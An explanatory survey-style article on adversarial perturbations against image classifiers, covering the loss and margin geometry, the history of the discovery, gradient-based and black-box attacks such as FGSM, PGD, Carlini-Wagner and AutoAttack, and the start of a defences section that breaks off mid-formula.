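# Why small, loss-aligned perturbations fool image classifiers: attacks, defences and the geometry of decision boundaries

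## Image classifiers, decision boundaries and the discovery of adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. A change too slight for a person to see can make an image classifier label a photograph of something else as an ostrich. Two groups of researchers discovered such perturbations independently around 2013, one while working on computer security and the other while trying to find out what neural networks had learned. Researchers have since found them for nearly every image classifier trained in the ordinary way, but they still don't agree on why the perturbations exist.

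These perturbations differ from ordinary noise in their direction. Training a classifier lowers its loss, a number that measures how badly it does on the training images. An attacker works out how to change each pixel to raise the loss, then changes the pixels accordingly.

### From pixels to a loss

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A grey pixel has one value and a colour pixel has three (red, green and blue). Most images use 8 bits per value, so each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 brings it into the interval from 0 to 1. An image with d values is then a single point in [0,1]^d, a cube with d dimensions. Most of the research uses three datasets:

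- MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each 28×28 grey pixels, so d = 784.
- CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs, 32×32 pixels, in ten classes such as frog and truck, so d = 3,072.
- ImageNet has large photographs, in its usual version of 1,000 kinds of object. Networks commonly take them in at 224×224 pixels, so d = 150,528.

Given an image x, a classifier computes one number for each class, the class score or logit z_k(x), and answers with the class whose score is highest. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

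p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_c exp(z_c)

The usual loss is the cross-entropy, L(x, y) = −log p_y, where y is the true class. Suppose a network with three classes gives a picture of a cat the scores 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck. The probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01, and the loss is 0.13. If a perturbation changes the scores to 3.5, 4.5 and 0, the probability of cat falls to 0.27, the loss rises to 1.32, and the network classifies the picture as a dog.

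The loss on an image nearly determines whether the classifier labels it correctly. If the loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the true class has more than half the probability, so the classifier must pick it. If the loss is above log C, where C is the number of classes (2.30 for ten classes), the classifier must pick another class. Between these values, the prediction depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the other classes.

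Training computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight of the network and moves the weights downhill. The input gradient, ∇ₓL, comes out of the same calculation with the roles swapped: hold the weights fixed and take the derivative with respect to each pixel value. For a small perturbation r,

L(x + r, y) ≈ L(x, y) + r · ∇ₓL(x, y)

A perturbation r is loss-aligned if the inner product r · ∇ₓL is positive, which means that it raises the loss to first order. For softmax with cross-entropy, the gradient is ∇ₓL = Σ_k p_k ∇ₓz_k − ∇ₓz_y. A step along this gradient lowers the true class's score relative to the average of all the scores weighted by p_k. Among the rival classes, those with the highest scores have the most weight in this average.

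### The decision boundary and the margin

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's two highest class scores are equal. It divides the cube of possible images into regions, each with one label. An image's margin is its distance, measured in a chosen norm, to the nearest point of that boundary.

A linear classifier with two classes classifies x by the sign of the score w · x, so its decision boundary is the flat surface w · x = 0. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) gives the margin as |w · x| / ‖w‖, the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. A large score therefore doesn't guarantee a large margin, because large weights can produce a large score even when the margin is small.

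Deep networks have no such formula. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a survey by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), states that current mathematics cannot fully describe the decision regions of these networks. Researchers instead have to search for perturbations that change the label. Finding one proves that the boundary is no farther away than the size of that perturbation, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor.

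Petersen and Zech define an adversarial example x′ by three conditions: it lies within a distance δ of x, a reference labelling puts x and x′ in the same class, and the classifier is right about x and wrong about x′. The definition needs the reference labelling, which stands in for human judgement, because a photograph with computed noise added is unlike the photographs in the dataset, so the data alone don't give it a label. In practice, researchers don't ask a person to label each image. They choose a perturbation size that is clearly too small to change the true class, and count every change in the classifier's label as an error.

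### Measuring size, and accuracy under attack

Three norms are in common use for the size of a perturbation r with entries r₁, …, r_d:

- ℓ∞, the largest single change: max |r_i|
- ℓ2, the Euclidean length: √(Σ r_i²)
- ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes: Σ |r_i|

The perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets every pixel value move by up to eight steps of the 8-bit scale. If all 3,072 values move by the full amount, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is

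√3072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74

Changing three of the 3,072 values from 0 to 1 gives nearly the same length, √3 ≈ 1.73, but that perturbation is far outside the ℓ∞ budget, and a viewer might well notice the specks. Whether a perturbation counts as small therefore depends on the norm. An ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit favours faint changes spread over the whole picture, while an ℓ1 limit favours strong changes to a few pixels, which Biggio and Roli liken to salt-and-pepper noise in *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field. The ℓ2 length also depends on the number of pixels. On a 224×224 colour image, the same 8/255 per value allows an ℓ2 length of 12.2, seven times as much as on CIFAR-10.

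Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Evaluators cannot try every perturbation, so they run strong attacks and count the images that are still labelled correctly. This method can overestimate robust accuracy but never underestimate it, and weak attacks make the overestimate large. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe another measure, the average margin over the test images, which needs no budget. Networks with ordinary training do badly on both measures, however well they score on unmodified images.

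### Two routes to the same discovery

People working on spam filters knew a version of this problem a decade before it reached computer vision. According to Biggio and Roli, Dalvi and colleagues, starting in 2004, and Lowd and Meek soon afterwards showed that changing a few words could get a spam message past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. The attacks first changed the words to which the filter gave the most weight.

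Many hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist attacks better than linear ones, and early evidence supported this hope. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files worked on only 0.025% of the malicious samples. Biggio's group suspected that the attack did so poorly because its design suited linear classifiers. An attack on a nonlinear classifier can use the gradient of the classifier's output to find which features to change, and in which direction.

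*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) used gradient descent to lower a classifier's score for the "malicious" class while staying within a maximum distance of the original sample. The attack evaded nonlinear detectors of malicious PDFs, though the score of neural networks was often so flat that the descent could not start without an extra term to pull the sample towards legitimate files. The attack worked only slightly less often against detectors that the attacker could not inspect. For these, the group trained a substitute detector on 100 samples and used it to craft the attack.

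The paper's one experiment on images was a demonstration against a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s in MNIST. The attack could change an image by a total of at most 5,000 grey levels, about 2.5% of the maximum possible across 784 pixels. It got a 3 classified as a 7, though the altered image only weakly resembled a 7. With the extra term, which here drew the image towards real 7s, the result looked like a blend of the two digits, and the classifier's score fell more slowly.

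In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied deep networks without an attacker in mind. According to Biggio and Roli, the team wanted to see which features of an image mattered to a network, so they looked for the smallest change that would alter its answer. They expected the background or the structure of the object to change, but the altered images, which they named adversarial examples, looked identical to the originals.

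Their search starts from an image x and a label l of the experimenter's choosing, and asks for the nearest image with that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0,1]^d

where f(x) is the classifier's answer. The last condition keeps every pixel value legal. Solving this exactly is hard, because the condition on the label is all or nothing and offers no slope to follow. They replaced it with a penalty:

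minimise c·|r| + L(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0,1]^d

The constant c sets how heavily distortion is penalised. When c is high, the search hardly changes the image and the label stays the same. Lowering c allows larger changes towards the target label l, and a line search looks for the value at which the label flips. For each c they ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates the function's curvature from successive gradients. This procedure would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, but for a neural network it gives an approximation, so the distances they report are upper limits on the true minimum distances.

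Szegedy and colleagues searched for small perturbations that would fool AlexNet, the network that had won the ImageNet competition in 2012. They slightly altered randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, and it labelled every altered copy "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The average distortion over 64 examples, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or fewer than two of the 255 steps. They had to magnify the differences tenfold to make them visible in print. The search succeeded on every image they tried, including when they applied it to an image network with about a billion parameters that had learned from unlabelled YouTube frames, and to several small MNIST classifiers, some of them purely linear.

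Adversarial distortions did far more damage than larger random noise. On MNIST, distortions averaging about 0.06 reduced a small network with two hidden layers from perfect accuracy on its training images to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused that network no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused 5%. At a standard deviation of 1, a person could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

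Perturbations made to fool one network can also fool another trained on different images, which suggests that the weakness is not just an accident of one network's training. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained networks of the same design on each. They perturbed test images until the first network misclassified all of them, then showed them to the second. The second network misclassified 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for noise of about the same size, a real but modest effect. When they enlarged the same perturbations from an average size of 0.06 to 0.1, the second network misclassified 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size.

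The way the search works would explain this jump. It stops as soon as it crosses the first network's boundary, and the second network's boundary need not lie at the same distance. Pushing further in the same direction can cross both. The 43% is near the top of the range for the four pairings of networks trained on different halves, where the error under stretched perturbations ran from 22% to 50%. Between two networks of different design trained on the same half, the error reached 98% when perturbations were transferred one way and 96% the other way. Shared data clearly helps, but a good part of the effect remains without it, and a quirk of one network or one training sample cannot explain that part.

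Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation, but they suggested that adversarial examples might lie in pockets too improbable to appear in a test set, yet so dense, like the rational numbers among the reals, that almost every image has one nearby. They said they lacked a deep understanding of how often such pockets occur. They also calculated upper bounds on the factor by which each of AlexNet's eight layers could increase the distance between two inputs. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is nearly 800,000. Bounds this large allow a tiny change in the input to grow into a large one, but they do not show that it does.

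### What an explanation has to cover

Later work confirmed the main observations and added to them. Any account of why these perturbations work has to fit the following.

- Nearly every image is affected. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues put it as strongly as the 2013 experiments do: for virtually any image that a network classifies correctly, some imperceptible perturbation changes the answer. A theory about a few unlucky images near the edge of their class will not be enough.

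- Random noise of the same size is harmless. Two-dimensional slices through the input space show the same thing as the MNIST tests: along random directions the boundary is a long way off, and along adversarial ones it is very close. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that the inner product of zero-mean noise with any fixed vector, the input gradient included, is zero on average. In d dimensions a random direction typically has only about 1/√d of its length along the gradient, or one part in 55 for CIFAR-10.

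- The wrong answers are often confident. A minimal perturbation stops at the boundary, where the top two classes are tied, so confidence shows up only when the attacker spends the whole budget. Goodfellow and colleagues did so with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack along the sign of the input gradient. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a budget at which people still read the digits easily, a simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of the images wrong with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong with a confidence of 97.6%, and on CIFAR-10 a convolutional network's wrong answers averaged 96.6%.

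- Perturbations transfer between networks with different designs and different training data. Goodfellow and colleagues, who trace the whole phenomenon to the near-linear behaviour of networks, called this the most intriguing fact about it.

- To people the perturbations look like noise. This holds even for a model simple enough to inspect completely. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s, for which the most damaging ℓ∞ perturbation follows directly from the signs of the weights. It raised the error from 1.6% to 99%, and a person looking at the pattern would not readily connect it with either digit.

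## How attacks are built and classified

For the logistic regression that separated 3s from 7s, the signs of the weights gave the most damaging ℓ∞ perturbation exactly. A deep network has no single set of weights that gives this perturbation, but its loss has a gradient at every image. Most attacks start from that gradient and treat the loss as linear.

### The loss-aligned step

Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓL(x, y) and δ for the perturbation. To first order, adding δ to the image raises the loss by g · δ, so the attacker's problem is

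maximise g · δ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The solution depends on the norm:

- In the ℓ∞ norm, every pixel value can move by up to ε, whatever the others do. Moving value i by ε in the direction of the sign of g_i adds ε|g_i| to the loss. The best perturbation is therefore δ = ε·sign(g), and the gain is ε·Σ|g_i| = ε‖g‖₁.
- In the ℓ2 norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g · δ ≤ ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points along g. The best perturbation is δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂, and the gain is ε‖g‖₂.
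- In the ℓ1 norm, the attacker has a total change of ε to share out, and each unit spent on value i earns |g_i|. It pays to spend everything on the single steepest value j. The perturbation is ε·sign(g_j) there and zero elsewhere, and the gain is ε·max|g_i| = ε‖g‖∞.

For a three-value image with loss gradient (3, −2, 1) and ε = 0.1, the ℓ∞ step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and raises the loss by 0.6. The ℓ2 step is about (0.08, −0.05, 0.03) and raises it by 0.37. The ℓ1 step is (0.1, 0, 0) and raises it by 0.3.

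In each case the gain is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. Hölder's inequality, g · δ ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p with 1/p + 1/q = 1, covers all these cases, since ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other and ℓ2 is its own dual. The inequality also gives the size of the smallest perturbation that brings a linear score f(x) to zero, which is |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖_q in the ℓp norm. The margin formula for linear classifiers in the previous section is the case p = 2.

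The derivation ignores the limits on pixel values, which must stay between 0 and 1. Attacks therefore clip the result to that range, and an ℓ1 attacker with a budget above 1 has to use the remainder on the value with the next-largest gradient magnitude. The derivation also ignores curvature, and the attacks below differ largely in how they handle it.

### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the ℓ∞ solution and nothing else:

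x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attack requires one gradient computation. In the best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After one step with ε = 0.007, GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. On the network's input scale, 0.007 is about the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, so the two pictures look the same. This attack also produced the high MNIST error rates in the previous section.

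Taking the sign discards the sizes of the gradient's entries, but if the entries follow a bell curve, the sign vector lies within about 37 degrees of the gradient in high dimensions. To get a particular wrong label t, the attacker lowers the loss for t by subtracting the sign term instead of adding it: x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, t)).

Because the loss surface curves, the gradient at the original image becomes a poor guide when an attack takes a single long step. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that Kurakin and colleagues measured FGSM error rates of around 63–69% on ImageNet for every perturbation budget ε from 2 to 32. The error changed by only about six points across a sixteenfold increase in the budget.

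Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking short steps and recomputing the gradient after each. In the ℓ∞ version:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project back into the allowed set, which here means clipping each value to within ε of the original and to the interval from 0 to 1.
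5. Repeat from step 2, and perhaps run the whole procedure again from other random points.

For an ℓ2 budget, step 3 uses the normalised gradient, and step 4 shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. Although its name includes "descent", the attack performs gradient ascent on the loss.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats all such methods as ways of attempting one problem, maximising L(x + δ, y) over the set of allowed perturbations. FGSM attempts this in one step, and PGD gets better results by taking several. The loss of a deep network has many local maxima, so PGD could have stopped at a poor one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The loss levelled off after a few iterations and ended at nearly the same value every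 time, although the end points were far apart, with angles of close to 90 degrees between them. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD.

They also found some adversarial perturbations whose inner product with the gradient at the original image is negative. These are not loss-aligned by the definition used here, even though each step in building them followed the gradient at that step's starting point. An attack can therefore succeed without alignment at the original image, although such alignment is an effective way to build one.

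*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as arguably the most widely used attack of its kind and as the standard benchmark for defences.

### Searching for the nearest error

FGSM and PGD spend a given budget. Other attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, as Szegedy's search did. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, do this by projecting repeatedly onto a flat approximation of the decision boundary. Suppose there are two classes and the sign of a score f decides between them. If f were linear, the shortest way to the boundary would be

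r = −f(x)·∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²

This vector has length |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖₂, which is again the margin. A network's score is nonlinear, so the step lands near the boundary without crossing it. DeepFool then recomputes f and its gradient at the new point and projects again, until the label changes. Because this process tends to stop on the boundary itself, DeepFool finally multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02 to cross it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the repeated projection is Newton's method for finding a zero of f.

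With more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary with the current class. DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap between the two classes' scores by the length of the difference between their gradients, then steps towards the nearest. If one rival scores 2 points below the current class with a gradient difference of length 10, and another scores 3 points below with a difference of length 30, the estimated distances are 0.2 and 0.1. DeepFool therefore steps towards the second, although its score is lower. To measure distance in a norm other than ℓ2, DeepFool divides by the dual norm instead. For ℓ∞, this is the ℓ1 norm, and DeepFool moves along a sign vector, as FGSM does, but only as far as the estimated boundary.

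DeepFool is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, but in practice it is fast and its results are close to those of slower methods. On one CIFAR-10 network it took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with more than 50 for Szegedy's search, and found slightly shorter perturbations. FGSM took 0.18 seconds, and its perturbations were about five times as long as DeepFool's. The comparison with FGSM favours DeepFool because it measures ℓ2 length, which the sign step does not minimise, and because it uses one ε for the whole dataset, large enough for FGSM to fool 90% of the images.

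Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the form of Szegedy's search, a distance plus a weighted penalty, and replaced nearly everything inside it. For a target class t they solve

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ)

with f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

The penalty f is calculated from the class scores z. It is positive while any other class scores higher than t, and it stops decreasing once t leads by κ. With κ = 0, the search settles just past the boundary, and a higher κ makes the classifier more confident in the wrong class. The attack substitutes x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1) and optimises over w. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, each pixel stays between 0 and 1 without clipping, which could leave the optimiser stuck. The attack tries 20 values of c in a binary search for the smallest one that works, running up to 10,000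 steps of Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, for each value.

Carlini and Wagner chose the penalty by experiment. They compared seven candidates and found that the best gave perturbations about three times smaller than the worst. They report that cross-entropy, until then the usual choice, did worst. Their explanation is that the target's class score rises almost in a straight line between an image and its adversarial version, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve. Penalties that follow the probability are nearly flat around the original image and steep near the boundary, with measured average gradients of about 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻¹ respectively. A weight c large enough to start the search is then hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end, and the search no longer keeps the distance small. A penalty based on the difference between class scores avoids the problem because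 it changes at a steady rate.

The perturbations were so small that rounding pixel values to the 8-bit scale, which can erase a change of a fraction of a step, sometimes undid the attack. When that happened, adjusting one pixel value at a time always restored it. In an extreme case on ImageNet, changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel was enough to make the network Inception v3 give wrong labels.

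The attack has to be adapted for other norms. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient acts on one pixel at a time. The ℓ∞ version therefore penalises every change above a threshold τ by adding up the excess (*Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, 2019). The search then lowers τ step by step. The ℓ0 count, which is the number of changed pixels, has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner run the ℓ2 attack, freeze the pixels that contribute least, and repeat with the rest until only a small set is left. An older method, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) of Papernot and colleagues, builds up the set of changed pixels instead. It uses the gradients of the class scores to pick the most influential pixels and changes them until the label flips or it reaches a limit on the number of changed pixels.

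### AutoAttack

All of these attacks have settings, and bad settings make classifiers look more robust than they are. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as the two main causes of PGD's failures.

The trouble with the cross-entropy is that its gradient shrinks to nothing when the classifier is very sure of the true class. If p_y is close to 1, every term in the gradient is close to 0, and the computer may round it to exactly 0. The sign of 0 is 0, so PGD stays where it is. A classifier can get into this state without being any more robust. Multiplying all its class scores by 1,000 changes none of its labels, but it pushes the probabilities to 0 and 1. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio:

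DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

where z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest scores. The cat picture from the previous section, with scores of 5, 3 and 0, has a DLR of −(5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = −0.4, and multiplying the scores by 1,000 leaves it at −0.4. The value becomes positive only when the label is wrong. On one CIFAR-10 model with badly scaled scores, an attack on the cross-entropy left 79.7% of the test images correctly classified. A targeted version of the DLR attack left 41.2%.

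Auto-PGD adjusts the step size automatically. It begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed set, and checks its progress at fixed points, the first after 22% of its iterations. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. The choice of loss function mattered more than the step-size method. Averaged over 43 defended models, the best ordinary PGD left a robust accuracy of 54.8% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.5% with the DLR loss. Auto-PGD lowered these to 54.0% and 48.5%.

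AutoAttack combines four attacks with all their settings fixed:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, for 100 iterations.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the DLR, run once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- FAB, an attack that looks for the nearest error by linearising the boundary, much as DeepFool does, also run on nine classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

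AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. The combination matters because each attack is weak on some models. On the model where it did worst, the cross-entropy attack left robust accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best of the four did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for the targeted DLR attack. On 48 of 49 published models, the ensemble found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimal test, not a final one, and it became the field's standard test. By 2022 RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranked more than 120 defence models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

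### Attacks without gradients

An attacker who can't see inside a classifier can still send it images and observe its outputs. The oldest way to use this access is to train a surrogate network, often on images that the target has labelled. The attacker computes a perturbation for the surrogate with any gradient attack, then sends the perturbed image to the target. This relies on transfer, which works better when the perturbation goes well past the surrogate's boundary. Carlini and Wagner raised κ in their attack to achieve this, and the perturbations they made on an undefended network also fooled a defended one.

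Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, report that perturbations made against several surrogate models at once can succeed up to 100% of the time in some settings. They say the main drawback is that training a good surrogate usually requires data similar to the target's training data. Papernot and colleagues had avoided this need by using synthetic images labelled by the target, but their method had worked only for simple data such as MNIST.

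If the target returns scores or probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient g numerically. Nudging one pixel value up and then down and comparing the losses gives one entry of g. At two queries per value, a single attack step on a 224×224 colour image takes 301,056 queries. Later methods nudge many values at once along random directions, or restrict the search to a space with fewer dimensions.

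*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not estimate the gradient. It searches randomly over perturbations that change nearly every pixel value by exactly +ε or −ε, as FGSM does. The attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of a random colour. At each step it picks a square at a random position and sets the perturbation in each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε. It keeps the change only if this narrows the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. On a 224×224 image, the squares shrink from about 50 pixels across to 3 over 10,000 queries.

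On three ImageNet networks with ordinary training, this crude procedure failed on at most 0.3% of the images and needed an average of 197, 73 and 31 queries, respectively. For one of them, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the opening stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images. However, the perturbation limit of ε = 0.05 was generous. It is nearly 13 steps of the 8-bit scale, about three times what Croce and Hein allowed on ImageNet.

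Most of the attack's efficiency comes from changing pixels in squares. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of pixels at scattered positions, each with its own random sign, the average number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401. They attribute this to the small square filters that a convolutional network first passes over the image, because a square patch completely covers the filter at more positions than any other shape of the same area. The search never uses a gradient, so flat or misleading gradients don't hinder it.

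Some systems return only a label. A small change to the image then usually changes nothing in the output, so there is no slope to estimate and no score to improve. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues gets round this by starting from an image that is already wrong and working back towards the original. For an untargeted attack the starting image is random noise, and for a targeted one it is any picture that the model puts in the target class. Each step has two parts:

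1. Move a short way in a random direction while keeping the same distance from the original, and check that the label is still wrong.
2. If it is, move slightly towards the original, and keep the new point if its label is still wrong.

The walk follows the boundary because a point well inside the misclassified region can always move closer to the original image. The attack also adjusts its step sizes. Where the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of a step, about half of the sideways moves should stay in the misclassified region. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much for steps of that length, and the attack shortens them.

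Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with attacks that have full access to the network. On ResNet-50, the median squared length of its perturbations was about a third larger than DeepFool's, but less than half that of the Carlini–Wagner attack at its default settings. An attacker without the gradient needs more queries but loses hardly any precision. Brendel and colleagues also used the Boundary Attack to fool two commercial image-recognition models from Clarifai.

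Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, reduced the number of queries by estimating a gradient from the labels. The attack adds noise until the label changes, then uses binary search to find the boundary between the noisy image and the original. It queries the model with slightly perturbed copies of the image at that boundary and averages the perturbations, reversing the sign of those that don't cause a misclassification. The average points roughly at right angles to the boundary. The attack steps in that direction, returns to the boundary by binary search, and repeats. According to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, HopSkipJumpAttack beat the Boundary Attack against several defences on MNIST when both had the same number of queries. Most later work has tried to reduce the number of queries further. *ADBA* (2024), for example, compares two directions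 by trying both at the same distance. If only one fools the model, that direction is better, so the attack doesn't need to locate the boundary exactly.

### Four ways to classify an attack

The field's vocabulary grew piecemeal, so the same attack can have different names. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives official terms. Under these terms, all the attacks described so far are evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters an input to a trained model. A poisoning attack tampers with the training data or the model itself. Evasion attacks differ in their goal, what the attacker knows, what they optimise and what they are allowed to change.

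**Goal.** An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label that the attacker has chosen. Targeted attacks are harder, but trying several target classes in turn can work better than an untargeted attack, even when any wrong label will do. In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, trying nine target classes beat the untargeted DLR attack in 35 of 36 cases. Results for targeted attacks also depend on how the target is chosen, and Carlini and Wagner report separate figures for the easiest class, a random class and the hardest class.

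Attacks can be classified by what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system and a black-box attacker as one who can do little more than query it. A gray-box attacker falls between the two and might know the architecture but not the weights. Black-box attacks are score-based if the model returns confidences and decision-based if it returns only labels. Transfer attacks don't fit neatly into this scheme. NIST and Brendel et al. treat them separately, while *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) classifies them as decision-based.

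Few outsiders have white-box access to a commercial system, but Vassilev and colleagues justify studying white-box attacks as a test against the worst case. Real attackers may not use optimisation at all. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 inputs the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images.

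Some attacks minimise the size of the perturbation, and others maximise the loss within a budget ε. The first kind gives the distance from each image to its nearest known error. Robust accuracy at any ε can then be estimated as the share of images whose distance is greater than ε. An attack with a budget estimates robust accuracy at only one ε, but it can concentrate its search there and usually takes less compute.

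Attacks can be classified by the changes they are allowed to make. Most research limits a norm of the perturbation, because norms are easy to compute with. Carlini and Wagner use three norms and say that none matches human perception perfectly. Attacks that change only a few pixels use the ℓ0 count, which is the number of pixels changed. A patch attack changes only one region, with no limit on how visible the change is, so it suits physical objects. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition system miss the wearer or take them for someone else, and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs. Such objects have to work from many angles and in changing light, so attackers average the gradient over many simulated views before each step, a technique called expectation over transformation.

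Rotating or shifting an image can also fool a classifier. A person hardly notices a small rotation, but it changes many pixel values by large amounts and so falls far outside the usual norm budgets.

A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that changes a classifier's prediction on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build one by going through a sample of images. Whenever the current pattern fails to fool the classifier on an image, they add the smallest extra change that does, then shrink the total if it exceeds the size limit. The pattern can then be added to new images without further computation, and it often works on networks other than the one used to build it.

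The table places the main attacks on these four axes.

| Attack | Goal | Knowledge | What it optimises | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy's search | chosen label | white-box | size | ℓ2 |
| FGSM | either | white-box | loss within budget | ℓ∞ |
| PGD | either | white-box | loss within budget | ℓ∞ or ℓ2 |
| DeepFool | any wrong label | white-box | size | ℓ2, adaptable to other norms |
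| Carlini–Wagner | chosen label | white-box | size | ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ |
| JSMA | chosen label | white-box | number of pixels | few pixels |
| AutoAttack | any wrong label | white-box, with one score-based part | mostly loss within budget | ℓ∞ or ℓ2 |
| Surrogate model | either | black-box or gray-box, by transfer | depends on the attack used | depends on the attack used |
| Square Attack | either | black-box, scores | loss within budget | ℓ∞ or ℓ2 |
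| Boundary Attack | either | black-box, labels | size | ℓ2 |
| HopSkipJump | either | black-box, labels | size | ℓ2 or ℓ∞ |
| Universal perturbation | any wrong label | white-box | share of images fooled within budget | one norm-bounded pattern for all images |
| Eyeglass frames | either | white-box | loss | any change within one region |

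## How defences are built and how well they hold

A gradient attack can succeed only if there is a misclassified input within the perturbation budget and the gradient leads to it. Many published defences turned out to remove only the gradient, which stops many attacks but leaves the classifier as fragile as before.

Defences fall into five groups according to what they change:

- Some change the training, usually by training on perturbed images.
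- Some change the input before the classifier sees it, for example by blurring it, adding noise, or rebuilding it with a generative model.
- Some change the gradients that an attacker sees and leave the wrong answers where they were. Few people set out to do this, but it happens often.
- Detectors add a decision about whether to accept an input at all.
- Certified defences change what the defender can promise. They come with a proof that no perturbation up to a given size changes the prediction.

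*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a review of 186 robust models, calls adversarial training the most widely studied and benchmarked of these families. The results of adversarial training have also held up best.

### Adversarial training

Logistic regression is the easiest place to start, because there the worst perturbation has a formula. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and the score w · x + b. The ordinary loss is softplus(−y(w · x + b)), where softplus(z) = log(1 + exp(z)). An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can lower y(w · x + b) by at most ε‖w‖₁, by the dual-norm argument of the previous section. The worst loss within the budget is therefore

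softplus(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w · x + b))

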